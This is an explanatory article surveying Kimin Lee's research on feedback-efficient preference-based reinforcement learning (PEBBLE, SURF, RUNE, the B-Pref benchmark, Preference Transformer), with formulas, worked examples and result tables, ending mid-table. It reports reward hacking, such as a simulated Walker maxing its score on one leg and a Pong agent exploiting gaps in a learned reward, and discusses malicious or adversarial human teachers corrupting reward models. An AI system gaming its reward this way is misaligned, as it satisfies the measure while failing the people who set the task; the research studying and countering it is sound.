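# Kimin Lee's influence on feedback-efficient reward learning and alignment with human feedback

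## Learning a reward from human comparisons, and the groups Lee worked with

Kimin Lee is a machine learning researcher at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea. Between 2021 and 2023, he and his co-authors published a series of methods for using a small number of human judgements to teach an AI system what people want. Most of that work belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. In preference-based RL, a person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns the reward from those picks, so nobody has to write it by hand.

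Writing a reward by hand is hard, partly because behaviour can be difficult to measure. A robot that pours liquids, for example, may need a thermal camera before a computer can score the pouring. Good behaviour also has several sides. A steady walk involves speed, energy use and an upright torso, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. An RL agent then tends to exploit whatever the formula left out, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged figure called Walker on the reward that came with a standard set of test tasks, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they replaced the formula with 200 human comparisons, Walker learned to walk on both legs. They made the comparisons themselves and judged the gait by eye, so the repair is more a demonstration than a measurement.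 The original failure is harder to dispute because the formula gave a perfect score to the wrong gait.

### The loop

The modern form of the method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from rankings, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. The 2017 team made the idea work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

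1. The agent acts in its environment, and an RL algorithm updates the agent's policy (the network that chooses its actions) to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of segments, clips one to two seconds long, and sends them to a teacher. The teacher marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model, the network that predicts reward, to all the comparisons so far. The updated model then supplies the rewards for the first process.

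A formula has to connect predicted rewards to human choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the predicted rewards over segment A and call the total $R_A$; do the same for segment B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose A's total is 2 and the other total is 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the reward model predicts a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%, chance that the teacher picks A.

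Training compares this prediction with the actual answer through the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B and 0.5 for a tie. If the teacher picks A, as the model predicted, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the teacher picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the totals has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more than an expected one.

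The formula depends only on the difference between the totals (102 and 101 also give 0.73), so comparisons can never fix where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. The formula also gives a wrong answer almost no probability when the gap is large, but people misclick at a fairly steady rate however obvious the choice. To account for this, the team assumed that 10% of answers were random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. With a gap of 10 between the totals, one misclick produces a loss of about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one.

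The results were strong for the amount of human effort. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to answer an average query, a request to compare two segments. With 700 human answers, agents came close to ordinary RL with the true reward on the simulated robotics tasks. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 human answers per game, agents did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The team also taught a one-legged simulated robot, Hopper, to do backflips with 900 queries in under an hour, though no ready-made reward for backflips existed. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, so small differences between the results from human and automatic teachers deserve little weight.

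The team also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the task, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless identical volleys. Agents can therefore exploit a learned reward too, and the teacher has to keep providing comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes.

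### Why the loop was expensive

Off-policy RL algorithms store past experience and learn from it many times. Each stored step carries the reward that the model predicted at the time, which becomes out of date when the reward model is updated during training. Christiano and colleagues instead chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience gathered by the current version of the agent. These cope better with a changing reward, but the agent needs far more practice to reach a given standard, and the teacher has to supply useful comparisons throughout that longer training. Lee and colleagues argued that this inefficiency still left a large burden on the human, and designed PEBBLE to make old experience usable again.

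The 2017 team had been less worried about the cost of labels. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would therefore save $18, and they concluded that further savings were already bringing diminishing returns. That calculation assumes that almost anyone can label. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argued in *Preference Transformer* that control tasks need feedback from experts, because answers from crowdsourcing platforms can be noisy and training labellers takes substantial effort. They did the labelling themselves. The case for using fewer labels is thus stronger for robot skills that only a specialist can judge than for Atari games, where cheap labour may be good enough. *UBP2* (2026) still learns from pairwise comparisons and treats them as a limited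 budget to plan around.

### The language-model branch

Most people who know this technique know it through chatbots. It belongs to a wider family of methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which train a model on a reward learned from human judgements. The best-known RLHF methods work on text. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to summarisation in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train language models to follow instructions. The method is largely the same as in 2017, with text in place of clips. People judge the model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the judgements, and an RL algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tunes the language model to score well. The tuning usually includes KL regularisation, a penalty for moving the model's output distribution away from the original's.

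This line of research did not come from Lee's work. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2020 summarisation paper, which appeared a year before PEBBLE. The instruction-following paper came out after PEBBLE, so its date doesn't rule out Lee's influence, but its method uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and lacks the reuse of old experience that distinguishes PEBBLE.

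Where Lee's papers discuss language models, they draw on other people's work. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based RL, cites the summarisation work as an existing success. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the success of RLHF in language as the reason for trying human feedback on image generators. The spread of RLHF-trained chatbots is therefore not evidence of Lee's influence. Such evidence has to come from fields that could have adopted his own methods, chiefly simulated robotics and image generation.

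### Lee's posts and collaborators

Lee received his doctorate from KAIST in 2020, where he worked in Jinwoo Shin's group. According to the *Members* page of ALINLAB, Shin's laboratory, he was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, hosted by Pieter Abbeel, before moving to Google Research and then returning to KAIST as an assistant professor. KAIST's *Researcher Page* lists him in the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI, with RL from human feedback first among his research areas.

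His papers help to date his moves between groups. Besides the four already named, two more are central to the work. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) supplements human answers with labels that the reward model generates. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) proposes RUNE, which steers the agent towards behaviour on which several reward models disagree.

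| Paper | Date | Lee's affiliation | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | June 2021 | UC Berkeley | Laura Smith, Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |
| *B-Pref* | November 2021 | UC Berkeley | Laura Smith, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |
| *SURF* | March 2022 | UC Berkeley | Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo, Jinwoo Shin (KAIST); Honglak Lee (Michigan, LG AI Research); Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |
| RUNE | May 2022 | UC Berkeley | Xinran Liang, Katherine Shu, Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |
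| Text-to-image paper | February 2023 | Google Research | Four others at Google; Hao Liu, Olivia Watkins, Yuqing Du, Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |
| *Preference Transformer* | March 2023 | Google Research | Changyeon Kim, Jongjin Park, Jinwoo Shin (KAIST); Honglak Lee (Michigan, LG AI Research); Pieter Abbeel (Berkeley) |

At Berkeley, Smith and Lee contributed equally to PEBBLE. Dragan joined them for the benchmark, on which Smith was second author. Dragan had already co-written papers on choosing informative comparisons and on how human irrationality distorts an inferred reward. The second topic is close to the benchmark's theme. Liang was first author of the RUNE paper and Shu was second. Lee and Abbeel are listed in a footnote to that paper as "equal advising", so Lee was guiding junior researchers while still a postdoc.

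Kimin Lee's Korean collaborations are older than his Berkeley ones. He, Shin and Honglak Lee published together in 2019 on how well RL agents generalise. Seo and Kimin Lee worked together on exploration in 2021, and Liang and colleagues built on the code Seo released from that project. Park was first author of SURF, with Seo second, and then shared first authorship of *Preference Transformer* with Changyeon Kim.

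Of the students in the table, only Changyeon Kim has a record that lists Lee as a doctoral adviser. Kim's curriculum vitae of September 2023 lists Shin and Lee as joint advisers, and Kim's homepage, which includes a 2024 workshop paper, still describes Kim as a KAIST doctoral student with the same two advisers. Park and Seo took their doctorates in Shin's laboratory. According to ALINLAB, Park finished in 2024 and went to the company Presto Labs. Seo finished in 2023, worked at the Dyson Robot Learning Lab in London and then became a postdoctoral fellow with Abbeel at Berkeley, as Lee had done before. Kimin Lee has kept ties to his old laboratory, and Kyungmin Lee, another of Shin's doctoral students, lists a preprint on video generation written with him and Shin.

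Only Kimin Lee and Abbeel appear on all six papers. Lee is first or joint first author on three, which is good evidence of a leading role. Students were the first authors on the other three, and they share credit for whatever influence those papers have had.

### What the papers say about safety

The safety argument in these papers is mostly the one Walker illustrates. Lee and colleagues warn in *B-Pref* that reward exploitation "may lead to unintended but dangerous consequences", and they list reducing it as an advantage of learning from preferences. PEBBLE and RUNE add that social norms are hard to write as a formula, which is a reason to let people convey them by judging behaviour.

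These methods assume a well-meaning teacher. Both *B-Pref* and *SURF* acknowledge that a malicious user could train harmful behaviour with the same tools, and Park and colleagues add that a method that makes good behaviour easier to teach may do the same for bad behaviour. They call for attention to safe adaptation in the real world but propose no safeguard. The *B-Pref* benchmark includes flawed scripted teachers, programs that answer queries in place of a person, and one of them flips 10% of its answers at random. A teacher who meant to do harm would instead choose which answers to falsify.

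## How PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE reduce the number of human judgements

PEBBLE came first, and SURF and RUNE extend it using its public code. Nearly all the published results come from scripted teachers, which answer every query correctly from the task's true reward.

### PEBBLE: better first queries and reusable experience

An untrained agent moves at random. Two clips of a four-legged robot twitching on the floor give a teacher almost nothing to choose between, so the first queries are largely wasted. Lee and colleagues therefore let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a query. During this pre-training, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

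$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, a list of numbers that describes the robot's position and movement, and $s_t^{k}$ is its k-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the agent's memory. The reward is log 2, or 0.69, if that neighbour lies 2 units away, and −2.30 if it lies 0.1 units away. Maximising these distances approximately maximises state entropy, a measure of how widely the agent's visits spread over the possible states. The agent therefore learns varied behaviours for the teacher to compare.

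Training then alternates between practice and queries. With a budget of 1,400 queries on the Walker task, the program sends 140 queries every 20,000 steps. It can pick pairs of clips at random, those on which three separately initialised reward models disagree most, or those whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Lee and colleagues mostly used the last method.

The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC trains a network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward that follows an action. For each stored step, the critic's target is the reward on that step plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. Out-of-date rewards distort these targets. Suppose an early reward model gave a lurching step 0.8, and the updated model gives similar steps −0.2. The memory then holds both figures for similar behaviour, and the critic's estimate falls somewhere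 in between. Each estimate also feeds into the targets for the steps before it, so the error spreads to other behaviour.

After each update to the reward model, PEBBLE replaces the old reward of every stored step with the new model's prediction. This relabelling takes computing time but no human time. It also lets the agent learn the task from its pre-training experience, because the steps it took before the first query now have rewards based on the teacher's answers.

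Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and called it Preference PPO. SAC generally needs less interaction with the environment than PPO, so they compared PEBBLE with SAC and Preference PPO with PPO, using SAC and PPO trained directly on the true reward as upper bounds. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC with 1,400 queries, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO with as many as 2,100. Each result is an average of ten runs. The 2017 team reported three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 1,400 queries would take a person 70 minutes to two hours.

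Robot-arm tasks required many more judgements. PEBBLE matched SAC on all six tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation problems, but it used between 2,500 and 50,000 queries per task. At the same speed, answering 50,000 queries would take at least 42 hours. PEBBLE needs less feedback than its predecessor, but the harder skills still required more than most people would be willing to give.

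In PEBBLE's ablation, Lee and colleagues added the components one at a time on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 queries. Relabelling greatly improved performance, and adding pre-training then sped up learning and raised the final score. Pre-training also helped Preference PPO on two of the three locomotion tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE. Query selection mattered less, since the two uncertainty-based rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot but made no difference on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks.

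Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and Hopper to do a backflip with 50, where the 2017 team had used 900. No true reward exists for these behaviours, so the evidence is a set of videos. Lee and colleagues also knew the system better than an ordinary user would.

### SURF: answers from the reward model itself

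The agent's memory contains far more pairs of clips than any teacher could judge. SURF, by Park and colleagues, uses the reward model to label some of the unjudged pairs. If the model gives one clip a high enough probability of being preferred, SURF treats that prediction as an answer, known as a pseudo-label, and trains the reward model on it alongside the human answers. It leaves out less confident predictions.

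For most tasks the threshold was 0.99. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means a minimum gap $\Delta$ between the two clips' total rewards:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} > 0.99 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta > \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$$

Over a clip of 50 steps, that is an average difference of about 0.09 per step, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Three tasks used a threshold of 0.999, which requires a gap of about 6.9. The threshold checks only the reward model's confidence, so a wrong prediction can pass it, and training on that prediction reinforces the mistake. Park and colleagues found that performance changed little across thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 but fell at 0.95.

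A pseudo-label at the threshold changes the model only slightly, because the slope of the loss is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a pair that the model rates as even. SURF's other component, temporal cropping, can make the change larger. SURF cuts a piece of between 45 and 55 steps from each of two 60-step clips. The pieces can start at different points but must have the same length, because the model compares total rewards. SURF computes the pseudo-label on the full clips and then trains the model on the cropped ones, where the model's predictions may be less certain. It crops the human-labelled clips too, so each human answer yields many slightly different training examples. SURF assumes that cropping wouldn't change the teacher's preference, but it could if the decisive moment, such as a dropped object, is cut off.

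In an ablation on Walker with 100 queries, adding either pseudo-labels or cropping to PEBBLE improved performance, and adding both worked best. The gain was largest with 50 or 100 queries. SURF also beat PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks tested, and on four of them it matched SAC trained with the true reward.

Their best-known example is Window Open, in which a robot arm slides a window. With 400 queries, SURF matched SAC while PEBBLE did much worse. Park and colleagues add that PEBBLE needs 2,500 queries to do as well, about six times as many. That figure comes from the earlier PEBBLE paper, which used 10-step clips, whereas SURF trained on clips of about 50 steps. Tests in the PEBBLE paper suggest that the reward model learns more from longer clips, so clip length may explain part of the sixfold difference. The comparison at 400 queries is fairer because Park and colleagues ran both methods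 themselves with clips of similar length, though only five times each.

### RUNE: exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's pre-training rewards any unfamiliar state, whether or not it has anything to do with what the teacher wants. Liang and colleagues looked for a form of exploration that takes account of the teacher's answers. PEBBLE already averages the predictions of its three reward models. Wide disagreement among them suggests that the teacher's answers have not yet settled the reward, so RUNE adds a bonus for it:

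$$r^{\text{total}} = \text{mean} + \beta_t \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. Suppose the three models score action A at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and action B at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. B has the higher mean, 0.51 against 0.50, but the standard deviation is about 0.245 for A and 0.008 for B. Adding the standard deviation times the starting weight to the mean gives A a total of 0.512 and B a total of 0.510. The agent tries A, and the teacher may then judge it. Once the weight has fallen to 0.02, A's total is 0.505 and B's is higher. The bonus therefore affects choices between actions with similar mean scores early in training and has little effect later.

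The table gives some of the final success rates that Liang and colleagues reported, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
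| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

Five runs are too few to show much when the results vary this widely. For Door Unlock with 5,000 queries, the gap of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could easily have produced it. The improvement on Door Close may come down to a single run, since four complete successes and one complete failure would give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40. But across all twelve comparisons with PEBBLE, RUNE's mean was higher in ten and equal in two, which suggests a small real benefit, though they cover only six tasks.

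### Informative queries may be about the wrong behaviour

Choosing informative queries had helped little in PEBBLE's simpler tasks, and *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggested why. PEBBLE draws its queries from the agent's whole memory and looks for those that would most improve the reward model overall. But once a robot has learned to stand, its memory still holds hundreds of clips of it falling over. A query comparing two falls may correct the reward model without helping the robot, which now needs to learn to walk.

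Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simple navigation task, in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal. They ran PEBBLE with queries chosen either at random or by disagreement, and plotted the chosen clips against the places the agent was visiting at the time. Most of the clips came from elsewhere. The agent learned considerably faster when they took queries only from its recent behaviour.

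Their method, QPA, applies that rule to PEBBLE and also trains the agent more often on recent experience. It takes about 20 lines of new code. On locomotion tasks, performance fell when they went back to drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole memory. This is better evidence than the navigation plot because only the source of the queries changed. One risk of the rule is that a reward model that is accurate only around the agent's current behaviour may be a poor guide to better behaviour that the agent has not tried recently.

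### Later comparisons and extensions

A comparison by another group gives QPA mixed support. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) tested PEBBLE, SURF and QPA against their own method, R4. R4 learns from ratings of single clips, such as bad, neutral or good. The table shows mean final scores and standard deviations over five runs with a scripted teacher.

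| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 246 ± 214 | 367 ± 205 | 627 ± 199 | 737 ± 173 |
| Walker-stand | 154 ± 31 | 293 ± 114 | 215 ± 101 | 594 ± 224 |
| Cheetah-run | 464 ± 187 | 496 ± 106 | 502 ± 113 | 748 ± 61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 107 ± 185 | 142 ± 194 | 59 ± 138 | 501 ± 198 |
| Quadruped-run | 215 ± 234 | 120 ± 178 | 63 ± 120 | 451 ± 86 |
| Humanoid-stand | 30 ± 32 | 5 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 | 537 ± 157 |

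QPA's mean is higher than PEBBLE's on three of the six tasks, but by a wide margin only on Walker-walk. SURF's mean is higher than PEBBLE's on four. Neither addition looks like a dependable improvement outside its designers' own experiments.

R4 has the highest mean on every task, but its teacher rates clips instead of comparing them. Kharyal and colleagues counted one rating as equal to one comparison, so the teacher in a comparison method has to watch twice as many clips for the same number of answers. Each rating can also carry more information. On Walker-walk, the scripted teacher starts with 16 rating bands, which gives up to four bits per answer, while a choice between two clips gives at most one. R4's lead may therefore come as much from the richer answers as from a better way of learning from them. R4 also keeps PEBBLE's version of SAC and relabels all stored experience after each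 reward update, a step that Lee and colleagues designed for learning from comparisons.

*UBP2*, from a group at the University of Toronto, is a more direct successor to RUNE. It also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, and plans ahead with bonuses for uncertainty about rewards, the environment and long-term value. Across ten Meta-World tasks, its success rate over the course of training averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic performs. The Toronto group then removed the bonuses one at a time. The average slipped to 75.5% without the reward bonus, which is the part that resembles RUNE, and fell to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment. Uncertainty about the reward thus seems to be a less useful guide to exploration than RUNE's design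 implies, at least once an agent can plan with the other two bonuses.

Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) extended PEBBLE directly in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, REED, also trains the reward model to learn how actions change the environment. Like SURF, REED learns from clips that no teacher has judged, but it doesn't have to guess the teacher's answers. In ten-run tests reported in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), PEBBLE with REED beat SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net on locomotion tasks. On manipulation tasks it was consistently among the best, especially with little feedback.

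PEBBLE was still in use in October 2026. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a robot a new task without collecting any human judgements on it. They collected 100 human answers on each of a few related tasks, matched pairs of clips from the new task to similar pairs from the old ones, and carried the answers over as pseudo-labels. They then trained the agent with PEBBLE. PrefO2O gives doubtful pseudo-labels less weight, whereas SURF drops them. It matched or beat preference-based RL trained on correct answers for the new task. PEBBLE was a convenient standard component, and Wang and colleagues say that another online method could replace it.

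### Fewer labels for language models

Lee has since worked on the same shortage of labels in language models. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) began with 2,000 labelled pairs of responses, 3.3% of the public UltraFeedback dataset. They trained a model on those pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit preferences without a separate reward model. The model then wrote two responses to each new prompt and labelled as better the one whose probability had grown by the larger factor since before the preference training. Kim and colleagues trained the model on these labels and repeated the process with further prompts.

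This is close to SURF's idea, except that Kim and colleagues keep the doubtful labels. They soften the least confident ones, so a label might count 90% for one response and 10% for the other instead of entirely for one. They identify the doubtful labels by extrapolating from the current model to a hypothetical one with stronger preference training, because a model is bad at catching its own errors.

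On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of response quality, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 7.58% to 15.39%. Kim and colleagues report that it also scored higher than a model trained on all the dataset's labels. It still had the prompts from the other 58,000 examples, but not their labels.

Lee and Jinwoo Shin co-authored both this paper and SURF, so the resemblance is probably no accident. Both papers also cite FixMatch, a 2020 image-classification method that trains a model on its own confident predictions. The language-model work continues research Lee had already pursued in robotics, but pseudo-labelling did not begin with him.

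## Simulated teachers, real people and models of human judgement

A scripted teacher that never errs is a poor substitute for a person, because people misclick, forget how a clip began and sometimes can't tell two clips apart. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark to measure how much these flaws matter. They kept the scripted teachers, which answer instantly and let researchers score the trained agent exactly, but gave them similar flaws.

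### Six scripted teachers

All six teachers judge clips by the task's true reward. Their general form is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The rationality constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, it always picks the clip with the higher total. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of earlier steps. The three other settings are the error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold for skipping a query and the threshold for declaring a tie.

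| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs more often when the clips are close |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards a pair if both clips score poorly |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
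| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives most weight to the end of the clip |

Suppose one three-step clip earns rewards of (3, 0, 0) and another earns (0, 0, 2.5). The oracle prefers the first clip because its total reward is higher. The myopic teacher prefers the second because it multiplies the first clip's early reward by 0.9², which leaves 2.43. With the same discount, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight in the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks.

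Both thresholds are 10% of the reward the current agent earns on average over a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves. If that average is 20, the skipping teacher discards a pair when neither clip reaches 2, and the equal teacher declares a tie when the clips' total rewards differ by less than 2. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust $\beta$ in the same way. With $\beta = 1$, the stochastic teacher errs 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1 but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5, so its error rate depends on the scale of each task's rewards.

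### What wrong answers do

B-Pref has two walking tasks, for the two-legged Walker and a four-legged robot, and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. The main measure is the normalised return, which is the average true reward of an agent that learns from preferences, divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. For the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues used success rates. They ran each test ten times and averaged the middle half of the results, so that one unusual run would have little effect.

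PEBBLE beat Preference PPO on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. An error rate of 10% was enough to hurt performance, though Lee and colleagues plotted the drop without giving percentages. A reversed answer about an obvious pair does particular harm because unexpected answers change the reward model most. Lee and colleagues also tried the standard remedy of training the model towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but it barely helped.

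On the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers produced better agents than the oracle did. This is probably because the oracle must pick a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the reward model is then trained on that choice as a firm preference. The result supports letting human teachers call a tie or decline to answer.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries on that robot. Choosing pairs by disagreement or uncertainty worked best, as in the PEBBLE tests. Choosing queries to cover varied behaviour was no better than choosing at random and took longer. The equal teacher judged more of the uncertain pairs to be ties, but those pairs still led to higher returns. Asking more of the queries early or late in training made little difference.

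The advantage of choosing questions by disagreement may not carry over to offline RL, in which an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, found that this method beat random choice on only three of seven robot-arm tasks. Their own rule, which selects pairs on which estimates of long-term reward disagree, did best on all seven. It focuses the questions on deciding what the agent should do.

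### Shared code and unreliable teachers

Lee and colleagues' public B-Pref code contains scripts for PEBBLE, Preference PPO and the true-reward comparisons, along with all six teachers and three ways of choosing queries. A researcher can switch from the perfect teacher to the mistaken one by changing one number from 0 to 0.1. The instructions list the full settings for the robot-arm tasks as still to come, which makes those results harder to reproduce. The USC Lira Lab, a robot-learning group, keeps a copy on GitHub, but this is weak evidence of influence because it doesn't show how anyone used the code.

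Papers that adopt B-Pref's simulated teachers are better evidence. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) builds its method, TTP, on PEBBLE and follows B-Pref in simulating flawed teachers. It compares TTP with two 2024 methods from the same lineage. RIME, by Jie Cheng and colleagues, tries to identify wrong answers and reduce their influence, while MCP mixes preference data to soften the effect of errors. All three methods address the weakness that B-Pref exposed, but RIME and MCP assess answers one at a time, whereas TTP tracks who gave them.

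TTP learns a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$, together with one reward model for all of them:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

If clip A's predicted reward is 1 higher than clip B's, a teacher with a trust value of 1 has a 73% chance of choosing clip A. The chance is 50% at a trust value of 0 and 27% at −1. TTP can therefore ignore a teacher who guesses, and it can learn from a teacher who is consistently wrong by reversing that teacher's answers.

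Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone can't show which teachers are honest. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model at zero and trust every teacher equally, which lets the majority set the direction. In a simplified test without a robot, TTP found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one adversarial one, but in none of the 200 runs with one reliable teacher and three adversarial ones.

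On Sweep Into, with one of four teachers adversarial, TTP reached a success rate of about 85%. RIME reached roughly half that, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed. The adversarial test favours TTP because RIME and MCP were not designed for a teacher who reverses every answer. It also omits a subtler adversary who answers honestly most of the time but lies about the pairs that matter.

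### Preference Transformer

However flawed they are, the B-Pref teachers all judge by the task's true reward. People may use different criteria. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim and colleagues questioned two assumptions of the standard reward model, namely that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. A person watching a clip remembers what came earlier, and one striking moment, such as a fall, can settle the choice. Their model replaces the plain total with a weighted sum:

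$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The predicted reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip.

Suppose one robot earns rewards of 1, 1 and −1 over three steps, the last because it flips onto its back, while another earns 0.2 at every step. The robot that flips has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. If the flip gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two steps get 0.2 each, that robot's score becomes −0.2. The steady robot scores 0.2 whatever its weights, because they add up to 1. With these weights, the model gives the steady robot a 60% chance of being preferred.

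The network computes these quantities in two stages. A causal transformer, the type of network used in GPT language models, reads the states and actions in order, and its output for each step draws only on that step and earlier ones. A second layer turns each output into a reward and two vectors, $q_t$ and $k_t$. The product $q_i \cdot k_t$ scores the relevance of step $t$ to step $i$. A softmax function converts the scores for each $i$ into positive shares that add up to 1, and the average share is the weight:

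$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

Kim and colleagues used the weights only to fit the human answers. During RL, the agent receives $\hat r_t$ alone, so a decisive moment affects the agent only through the learned rewards.

They tested the model offline, with 100 to 1,000 queries per dataset, which usually took them ten minutes or less to answer. They also trained a standard reward model and an LSTM, an older type of network that remembers earlier steps but gives them equal weight. The table shows averages over four datasets per group, with eight runs on each. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. For AntMaze and locomotion, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The manipulation figures are success rates.

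| Tasks | Teacher | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Manipulation | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
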